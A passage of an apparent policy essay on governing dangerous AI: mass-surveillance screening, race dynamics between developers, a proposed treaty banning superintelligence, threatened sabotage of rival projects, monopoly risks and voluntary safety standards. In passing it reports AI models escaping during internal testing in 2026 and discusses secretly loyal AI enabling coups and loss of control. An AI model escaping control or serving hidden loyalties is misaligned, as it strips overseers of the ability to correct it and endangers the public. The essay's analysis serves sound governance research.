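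Follow-up also can't find people whom the screen never flagged. On average, the screen misses 0.8 of the 800 dangerous people, and each further check wrongly clears about as many again. That error rate would be excellent for preventing ordinary murders, but it might not be low enough if one attacker could kill a billion people. The 99.9% figure for dangerous people would also be hard to confirm, because there are very few known cases to test it on and a careful attacker will try to behave like everyone else. And an investigation that takes a week is too slow to stop an attack that takes a day to prepare.

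### Are individuals becoming more dangerous?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything similar. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who also found no strong trend. On one index of lethality per dollar, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon score about the same, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

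This is a good objection to the claim that the world is already becoming steadily more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a black ball would break the trend. Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the Hiroshima bomb, which worked by bringing two inert pieces of material together very fast, would have seemed absurd to anyone who didn't know the physics. He argues that dangerous new weapons usually come from better understanding, which helps people see where to search. AI may provide much more of it.

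Very few people want mass destruction for its own sake. Most violent groups want something else, such as territory or concessions, and governments can sometimes deter or bargain with them. The rest may be too incompetent to carry out a large attack. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, but neither achieved mass destruction with them. But a capable AI model could supply the expertise such groups lacked, so their failures are only limited reassurance.

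Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". An extreme, unlikely scenario that calls for more government is hard to weigh against an equally extreme one that calls for less. Bostrom's paper concentrates on scenarios that call for more government, and Hanson wants researchers to look just as hard for those that call for less.

### When the state is the danger

The most obvious risk of surveillance is a permanent tyranny. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellions and let an intolerant majority pursue people with unpopular beliefs. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. By its figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's, far larger shares than any small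 group has killed. A state that had to stay in power to carry out its mission would have reasons to crush dissent, hold back technologies that might create rivals, and develop the most dangerous weapons for itself.

The essay overstates how likely a future state is to repeat the worst behaviour of past ones, treating it as almost inevitable. It is more persuasive about how long a bad government might last. Earlier tyrannies ended through rebellion, military defeat or struggles over succession. A government that could hear every conversation could stop most rebellions before they began, and a single world government would have no foreign army to fear.

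Surveillance might increase the number of would-be attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so tightening surveillance could start a vicious circle. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade. If surveillance stopped 90% of attacks but produced ten times as many would-be attackers, the number of successful attacks would stay the same.

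A novel can't show how common this effect is, and Ćirković mainly calls for more research. He presents the idea as an addition to Bostrom's framework and defends Bostrom against critics who misread it. He proposes limiting totalitarianism and deradicalising potential attackers. Bostrom estimates that even halving the number of attackers would reduce the risk only slightly, but Ćirković replies that it would still gain time.

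Bostrom responds to the fear of tyranny by arguing that a surveillance system designed carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He may be right, but this depends on later governments respecting the original safeguards. The companies that supply the technology are a weak check on governments. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War* describes how Anthropic reportedly lost government contracts in a dispute over limits on the use of its AI, including for domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then contracted with OpenAI instead.

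### Defences instead of surveillance

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that technical defences could replace surveillance. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could reduce the harm from a biological attack. The essay treats such inventions as antidotes to black balls, and recommends fast progress across many technologies to find them. Suppose an urn holds one black ball and its antidote. Drawing one ball at a time gives a 50% chance of getting the black ball first, while drawing both at once ensures that the antidote comes with it.

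But an antidote, once discovered, still has to reach the people who need it. Defenders have to protect people everywhere, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. If an outbreak began with one case and the total doubled every three days unchecked, it would pass 8 billion in about 99 days. A vaccine that took 100 days to develop would be too late, but stored masks could help from the first week. This is a strong reason to prepare defences in advance, but a much weaker reason to speed up all technology. Bostrom also wants protective technologies to come first, but he doubts that this is enough where attack has a lasting advantage over defence.

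OODA Loop's *Democratization of Danger* cites dynamite as a hopeful precedent. When explosives became widely accessible in the early 1900s, free societies adapted through targeted regulation, better investigation and social norms, without becoming permanent police states. However, a stick of dynamite can kill only a limited number of people, so societies could survive the attacks they failed to stop and learn from them.

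### Surveillance that reveals less

Several proposals try to keep some of the protection of surveillance while reducing its threat to freedom. The science-fiction writer David Brin proposed mutual transparency in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cameras to spread regardless of the law, and compared two cities full of them, one where only the police can see the footage and another where any citizen can, including footage from inside police headquarters. He preferred the second because officials find it harder to abuse their power when the public can see them.

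The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in 2008 that equal access to information doesn't create equal power. A driver who sees a police officer's identity card still can't search police databases or arrest the officer. Opening the cameras to everyone would also help attackers learn whom the police were watching.

"Structured transparency" instead limits what each person can learn. In Bostrom's version, several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each decision-maker receives only the information the decision legitimately requires. For example, if police want to know which phones were near each of three crime scenes, cryptographic methods can find those numbers without showing the police any others. *Security without Dystopia* adds oversight of the monitors themselves, to ensure they follow agreed rules about information.

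Omohundro would build the limit into the sensor, which would provably reveal only specified events. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest combining proof-carrying code with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without disclosing the data behind it, to guarantee what information comes out and under which circumstances. Warden (2019), in *How can we stop smart sensors from spying on us?*, describes a simple component with a built-in limit. It is a small, cheap device that contains a camera and a trained model but only sends a signal when a person is in view.

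Running the 99.9% accurate screen inside such sensors could greatly improve privacy, because officials would see data about 8 million innocent people instead of 8 billion. But the alarms would be no more reliable. "Someone is preparing a biological attack" is also far harder to specify than "a person is in view", because attackers and vaccine makers use much of the same equipment.

People also need to be able to switch the sensors off. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Privacy at the Sensor* (2021), cameras on San Diego's streetlights stayed on after the city shut the project down, because nobody could turn them off without cutting power to the rest of the lamp post.

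Nielsen wants researchers to work toward "provably beneficial surveillance" as a counterpart to provably safe AI, which he thinks works only if good actors build the AI. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where it applies. Existing surveillance systems usually have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among bodies with different motives. Nielsen finds this encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try, but he hasn't yet proposed a design.

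### When watching people becomes necessary

For most dangers from AI, governments have better options than monitoring the public. Inspectors can monitor the chips as long as a dangerous model needs a large data centre, and a company can check what users ask for as long as the model stays on its servers. Neither method works once the model runs on ordinary computers, which becomes more likely as compute needs fall. An outside observer may then find it hard to distinguish someone running the model at home from someone playing a video game.

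Even then, many attacks need another input that is easier to control, such as synthetic DNA for a virus. A purely digital attack needs no such input, but defenders can often fix the software beforehand or restore the damaged systems afterwards.

Watching only a small group also makes alarms much more informative. Suppose 20,000 people have access to high-risk laboratories and one of them is dangerous. The same 99.9% accurate screen would wrongly flag about 20 people, so roughly one alarm in 21 would be real, compared with one in 10,000 for the whole world. Bostrom thinks closer screening of laboratory staff could meaningfully reduce the risk in the first years after a dangerous discovery, while using the discovery still takes special skills or equipment.

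The case for watching everyone therefore depends on a dangerous model running on ordinary hardware, an attack that needs no scarce materials, and damage that defences can't contain. It also depends on the surveillance working, which Bostrom judges by how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparation is, and whether observers can distinguish it from lawful activity. An attack that someone could prepare with AI in an afternoon, on a private computer, would be hard to detect by all three measures. The Panopticon might still catch it, because the tags would film everything people typed and everything on their screens. A milder system that kept screens private would probably miss it.

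## Banning powerful AI or giving one body a monopoly

Governments would have much less reason to watch ordinary people if nobody could build a dangerous model. A ban or a monopoly reduces the number of groups allowed to build the most powerful AI to zero or one. Supporters of either approach usually start from the claim that competition between builders is dangerous even if none of them wants to do harm.

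### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this claim into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

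A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards other teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, the n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team also runs an extra risk of ε whenever it wins, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when

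s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the calculated level of precautions, s, is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With µ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, s is 0.4 and the chance of a disaster is 60%. With only two teams, s is 1 and the risk disappears.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ still at 2, the chance of a disaster is as follows.

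| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, and so does more information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak gambles, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But more teams can also lower the risk. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five is seldom weak.

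The result about information is a problem for monitoring, because rivals can also use a published report on each company's progress to see how close they are. But the teams in the model can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Real competitors who agreed to slow down would need information about each other to confirm that everyone had done so, though publishing that information without an agreement could be worse than publishing nothing.

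The model makes the strong assumptions that one winner takes everything, precautions always slow a team down, and each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. It also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly. A team with no rivals would have no reason to rush, so this assumption almost guarantees that a monopoly comes out best. If nobody knows how to build a safe AI at any speed, even a single careful builder could fail, and it would be better if nobody built one.

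Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Excluding it may be too optimistic about governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) quote the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". They also note that the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more.

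### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody should build superintelligence, potentially for decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe that nobody knows how to give such a system goals compatible with human survival, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop both members and non-members from building superintelligence.

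The full treaty text (2025) sets rules according to how much computation a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the code and data beforehand and uses only approved techniques; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, when retraining a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

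The treaty's upper limit on training computation is less than a hundredth of what the largest runs used in 2025. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt work such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training computation, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

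Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic speeds, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an undeclared cluster of that size would be a poor way to break the ban. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would need approval to move any. A broken chip would count as working until officials had overseen its destruction.

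Scher and colleagues say that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their limit of 16 is therefore well below the size at which they are confident that inspectors could find a hidden cluster. They chose it partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

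Inspectors would then use cameras, power measurements and the other methods already described to check what the declared chips were doing. If those methods couldn't rule out forbidden training, the chips would have to be switched off. Factories that the coalition couldn't monitor would stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty generally couldn't buy AI chips, which would give them a strong reason to join.

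The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms make a fixed limit on computation steadily less effective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies to look for violations.

 

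Watching researchers is surveillance, though of far fewer people than the whole public, and officials would have to decide which ideas the researchers may pursue.

The coalition would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions against a country that openly defied the treaty. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. Gathering chips in known places would also make them easier for other countries to disable.

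Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments aren't yet willing to sign such a treaty, and propose building up to it in stages. A pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also warn against waiting until AI can speed up its own development, because inspectors would then have to control how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones, which is harder and more intrusive. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which suggests that AI may already have reached that point.

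Some AI companies now favour less strict limits. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe a November 30 memo in which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. On the same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. But the accord the leading laboratories signed at the White House in September is voluntary, and no new law has followed.

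### How long could a ban last?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the book's website, answers "No". Researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI eventually, or someone would get around the ban. Even research meant to explain how current models work could help people build more efficient ones before anyone knew how to make them safe.

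Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations when the ban begins. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it would take 10^24 after about four years and 10^22 after a little over eight, at which point developers could train the model without permission. At the more recent estimate of sixfold a year, reaching 10^22 would take about five years. If the restrictions on research cut the improvement to 30% a year, it would take about 35. Most of the delay a ban could achieve therefore depends on the research restrictions, which are its most intrusive and least tested part.

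The book's supporters hope to use that time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology. They argue that much more capable researchers might build a safe superintelligence on the first attempt, without the trial and error that science normally relies on. They mention genetic engineering as one possibility. Scientists would first have to develop the techniques and persuade parents to use them, and the children would then need at least 20 years to grow up and train, so the ban might have to last three decades or more. Greater intelligence also wouldn't guarantee that these researchers would be cautious or agree with one another.

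Scher and colleagues suggest other conditions for ending the ban, including a years-long record of solving AI alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. Another condition is the creation of a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence, so the ban could eventually give way to a monopoly.

### The Baruch Plan and a single world project

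Governments considered a world monopoly on a dangerous technology soon after the Second World War. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, wanted this authority to own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, including uranium mines, and to license and inspect the rest. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

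The Soviet Union wanted to ban bombs and destroy existing ones before setting up a control system, the reverse of the order in the American plan. It also refused to give up its veto when the United States and its allies had a comfortable majority in the United Nations. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet support. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949.

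The Baruch Plan required the Soviet Union to accept inspections and stop work while the United States still had its bombs. A company or country that leads in AI would face the same suspicion if it proposed a monopoly. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that avoids part of this problem by having the United States and China declare their chips on the same schedule and giving each a veto. Those terms make the treaty easier to accept than the Baruch Plan, but harder to enforce against either country.

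In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution allowed to build advanced AI. Others have called for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the CERN proposal to the Baruch Plan and report that it has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project.

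A joint project is in effect a ban with one exemption. It needs the same search for hidden chips, and it adds the problem of controlling the project. The race model implies that a joint project would remove the incentive to cut corners, but only if its members didn't race one another inside it. Their scientists would all learn the most advanced methods, and any government that expected the project to collapse would want its own scientists to bring those methods home.

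### One country or alliance in the lead

A national monopoly needs no agreement with rivals, which makes it easier to start and much more threatening to them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the proposal. They expect that China would easily see the huge facility by satellite and wouldn't wait for the United States to finish. The project would also need leading researchers, a large share of whom are Chinese nationals.

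In 2024, Dario Amodei proposed a version for a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente". He wrote that the democracies should secure their supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and deny adversaries the equipment to keep pace. They would then combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported them.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) replied that the entente would start a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if the first country to build AGI can't control it, both sides lose. Tegmark expected China to respond by racing too, and each side to neglect safety to get ahead. He based this on his judgement that developers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

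The argument depends mainly on a government's estimate of its chance of keeping control of the AI it builds. A government that put that chance at 95% might consider the race a terrible gamble but still worth taking, while at 5% it would be foolish to take part. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is more likely than a loss of control has more reason to want democracies to lead the race, but an alliance that wins by building something uncontrollable doesn't protect democracy.

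Tegmark would instead have each country allow "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with particular goals, once it meets national safety standards. AGI would have to wait for a quantitative guarantee like those for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001% per hour of use. The United States and China would adopt these standards in their own interest, then press other countries to follow. This would be much easier to start than a world treaty, but it would amount to a ban on AGI until somebody could provide the guarantee, so the two governments would still need to check on each other.

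### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would let several powers develop AI while preventing any of them from gaining complete dominance. They call their main idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers. If one country tries to build superintelligence, its rivals face disaster if it loses control of the AI and domination if it keeps control. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it finishes, and a country that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

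The sabotage could become more severe in steps:

- Spies read the developers' messages and find out what the project is doing.
- Hackers or insiders secretly damage training runs or make chips fail more often.
- Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- Missiles or other physical attacks destroy the same targets.
- The attacking country threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI.

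Defending a project against all this would be very hard. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that deterrence of this kind is already the default, so countries don't need a long treaty negotiation first. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments agree on what each step means, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only serves customers. AI systems might eventually carry out those inspections and report only whether a project complied.

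They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would prohibit, and because a treaty without verification or a threat of force would be "toothless". This is a fair criticism of a promise to stop, but it is weaker against Scher and colleagues' treaty, which includes both verification and a threat of force. The two plans overlap more than they appear to, since both require governments to find the large data centres and be ready to disable them.

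Sabotage has a serious weakness too, because governments have to recognise a dangerous project in time. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable explosion, but a bid for superintelligence may look like an ordinary training run. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that if AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. A rival that waited for clear evidence might then be too late, and one that acted early might attack a harmless project. If the chance of a mistaken attack were a hypothetical 5% a year, the chance of at least one would be 23% over five years and 64% over 20. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades, but they rely on leaders staying calm while it lasts.

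Deterrence works poorly on terrorists, who may have little to lose, so Hendrycks and colleagues would deny them powerful AI. Governments would license sales of advanced chips and track each one, much as they track enriched uranium. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft and stop users from getting help with weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these measures necessary because attackers have a lasting advantage in some fields. A water plant may run for years on software that nobody can update without stopping the pumps, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw. But export controls can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

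### The danger of a single powerful builder

Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing could make society less safe even if AI is as powerful as supporters of licensing fear. He notes that a general-purpose model can always do harm in the wrong hands, so a regulator who wants to rule out misuse must keep the full model away from the public and offer a restricted service instead. The few people with full access would gain a huge advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them.

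Others would then try to get the same access by theft, bribery or blackmail, or by seeking senior jobs in the companies and the licensing agency. Howard thinks the agency might become the most powerful group in the world. Having so few builders would also create a single point of failure and give those builders stronger commercial reasons to take risks.

Having only one builder reduces some risks. If each laboratory has a 1% chance a year of having its model stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 9.6% with ten independent laboratories and 1% with only one. But if a sole builder's AI goes wrong, or its leaders abuse it, nobody else has a comparable system to respond with, so society is less able to recover.

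Howard would regulate risky uses of AI rather than its development, and would let many people study and improve open models. He argues that developing a model can't be harmful in itself, because a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it. OpenAI's escapes in 2026 are strong evidence against this, because they happened during internal testing and training, before any release. His case for openness is more persuasive for problems that many defenders can fix quickly, such as flaws in regularly updated software, than for a new pathogen, which can spread faster than people can make a vaccine.

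Giving one body a monopoly on powerful AI could make it easier for someone to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. A leader with enough capable AI could do without them. The danger grows if the systems are loyal to one person, if somebody has given them secret loyalties, or if only a small group can use the most powerful ones. A monopoly deliberately creates the last condition, and it could make the other two worse because fewer outsiders would be able to examine the systems.

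Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse the powers in their treaty, much as it could misuse mass surveillance. They reply that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That is a good argument for a ban over an unrestricted race, but a much weaker one for a monopoly, which would leave a similarly small group in control unless others could restrain it.

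### Who gains from strict rules?

Rules that allow many companies to build powerful AI can still favour the largest. VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that testing and audits are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb. If these cost $20 million a year, for example, they would take 4% of a company's revenue if it earned $500 million, but 0.2% if it earned $10 billion. Sacks also said the approach would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

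Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. A rule that slowed everyone equally could preserve its lead.

This objection doesn't show that the plan is wrong. The fixed costs would fall mainly on developers of frontier models, so a firm adapting a small model would pay little. A waiting period before a new model can help with research would also restrain the leading developer, which has the most capable model to use. The objection would be stronger if the rules applied to every model or if Anthropic helped choose its own inspectors. But exempting small models carries a risk, since people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

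In September, Sacks argued for product liability instead of a system of approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability works well when a company can pay for the harm it causes and the victims can sue. A company worth $100 billion can't cover the cost of a $10 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

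### Dividing the authority

Those who want strict limits can reduce the danger of capture by separating the powers to build AI, inspect it and change the rules. The evaluators Amodei proposes placing inside companies would be more independent if a public agency paid them and the companies couldn't dismiss them. A single international project could give several governments access to the same systems, so that no director could secretly use them against the other governments. Each of these arrangements relies on someone monitoring the body that enforces the limits.

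In the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, a technical body runs the system from day to day under a director who may serve at most two four-year terms. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, can remove the director, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. An inspector from each country must approve any training run between the two limits.

The effect of such vetoes depends on what happens when the two countries disagree. If they disagree about a training run, it doesn't start, and the worst result is probably the loss of some useful research. But suppose a new algorithm makes the limit of 10^24 operations unsafe. The director can lower the limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council confirms it unanimously, so either country could bring back the old limit by refusing to agree. A safer rule would keep the lower limit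 in force until both countries voted to raise it, though a director could then restrict harmless work for as long as one country supported the restriction.

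## What happens when only the well-intentioned comply

A safety standard, whether it relies on proofs, audits or voluntary pledges, lowers risk only through the people who adopt it, and the people most likely to cause harm are the least likely to do so. Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants to be sure their AGI never invents bioweapons must impose that requirement and never run a version that fails to prove that it complies. This is good advice for a careful developer, but a terrorist group that wants bioweapons has no reason to follow it.

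### Counting danger instead of signatures

Suppose each actor who can build or use powerful AI has some yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and call the sum of these chances the total danger. If a standard removes a share r of the danger from everyone who adopts it, it cuts the expected number of catastrophes by the fraction

r × (adopters' danger ÷ total danger)

This formula doesn't include the number of adopters. A standard that 99% of actors adopt can remove nearly all the danger or none of it, as two hypothetical cases show.

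If 1,000 actors each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If 990 of them, picked at random, adopt a standard that works perfectly, only ten can still do harm, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%.

In the second case, ten actors each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the other 990 have none. The expected number of catastrophes is still one a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If only the 990 harmless actors adopt the standard, the chance stays at 65%.

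Replacing the standard with a barrier that stops 95% of attempts, whoever makes them, would cut each dangerous actor's chance from 10% to 0.5% and the overall chance to 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%. The barrier is less reliable than the perfect standard, but it works without anyone's consent.

The real world probably lies between these cases. The table includes a mixed case, in which 990 ordinary actors have a 0.05% chance each and ten dangerous ones have a 5% chance each. The barrier here stops accidents as well as attacks.

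| Where the danger lies | No measures | 990 actors adopt the perfect standard | 95% barrier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 1,000 actors | 63% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| About half in 990 ordinary actors, half in ten dangerous ones | 64% | 40% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Entirely in ten dangerous actors | 65% | 65% | 5% | 5% |

Accident risk is better pictured as spread evenly across developers, because careful developers have accidents too. OpenAI had a published safety framework when its models escaped in 2026. Standards therefore still have some value if only well-intentioned developers comply, but a long list of signatories is weak evidence about the risk of deliberate misuse.

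The barrier also has a weakness, because an attacker who fails may be able to try again. If failure has no consequences for the attacker and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. The barrier stays effective only if somebody notices the early failures and acts on them.

### Four kinds of non-complier

People ignore rules for different reasons, and a measure that works on one kind of non-complier may do nothing to another.

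| Non-complier | Why they ignore the rules | What can reach them | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Wants the harm that the rules forbid | Screening of DNA orders, police work, defences that make attacks fail | Voluntary standards |
| Careless developer | Thinks the danger is exaggerated, or hasn't considered it | Legal duties, audits, liability, safe tools that are ready to use | Standards that take expertise to apply |
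| Worried competitor | Fears that rivals will take the lead | Rules that bind rivals too, with checks | Appeals to go first alone |
| State that cheats in secret | Wants the others to hold back while it advances | Inspections, intelligence, chip tracking, threats of sabotage | Signed declarations, its own regulators |

Careless developers are the easiest to bring into compliance because their goals don't have to change. If the usual tools for releasing a model ran safety tests automatically, many careless developers would comply without deciding to, though a malicious user would turn the tests off.

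A competitor worried about its rivals and a state that cheats both respond to incentives, but they create different problems for inspectors. The competitor needs evidence that its rivals are complying, and will usually show its own records in return. The state will also supply records, but they may be false.

An actor's willingness to comply can also change. A company may comply happily while it is ahead and stop when it falls behind. A government may sign an agreement in good faith and start cheating after an election, or after its spies report (rightly or wrongly) that the other side has cheated.

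### When caution costs the lead

Precautions such as OpenAI's new monitoring raise a developer's costs. If they cause careful developers to fall behind less careful ones, a standard can increase the overall risk even though it makes each developer that adopts it safer.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 version dropped this commitment. The company's reason, given in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

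A pause by only the careful developers can increase the overall risk of catastrophe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a careful company has a 70% chance of being first to build a dangerous kind of AI, and its version carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. A reckless rival has the other 30% chance, and its version carries a 10% risk. The overall risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%. If the careful company pauses, it halves the risk from its own version, but its chance of being first drops to 30% and the rival's rises to 70%. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 7.2%, nearly double what it was without the pause.

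But this result holds only if the company is much safer than its rival. If its AI carried an 8% risk, pausing would lower the overall risk from 8.6% to 8.2%. Developers are not neutral judges of their own safety, because each would like to believe that it is the careful one.

Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but they think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, since a clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. And the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger a pause. On balance, they prefer an honest, weaker promise to a strong one that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

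The change has a downside outside the race between companies. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic now only recommends that the whole industry protect model weights well enough to stop a state from stealing them. A thief who never intended to follow any rules would gain a frontier model without the expense of training one.

Williams and Freund also argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Amodei's November proposals largely did that. The company has since delayed training its next model by six weeks without waiting for its rivals, so competition evidently does not prevent a leading developer from making at least a short delay on its own.

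### Open-weight models a few months behind

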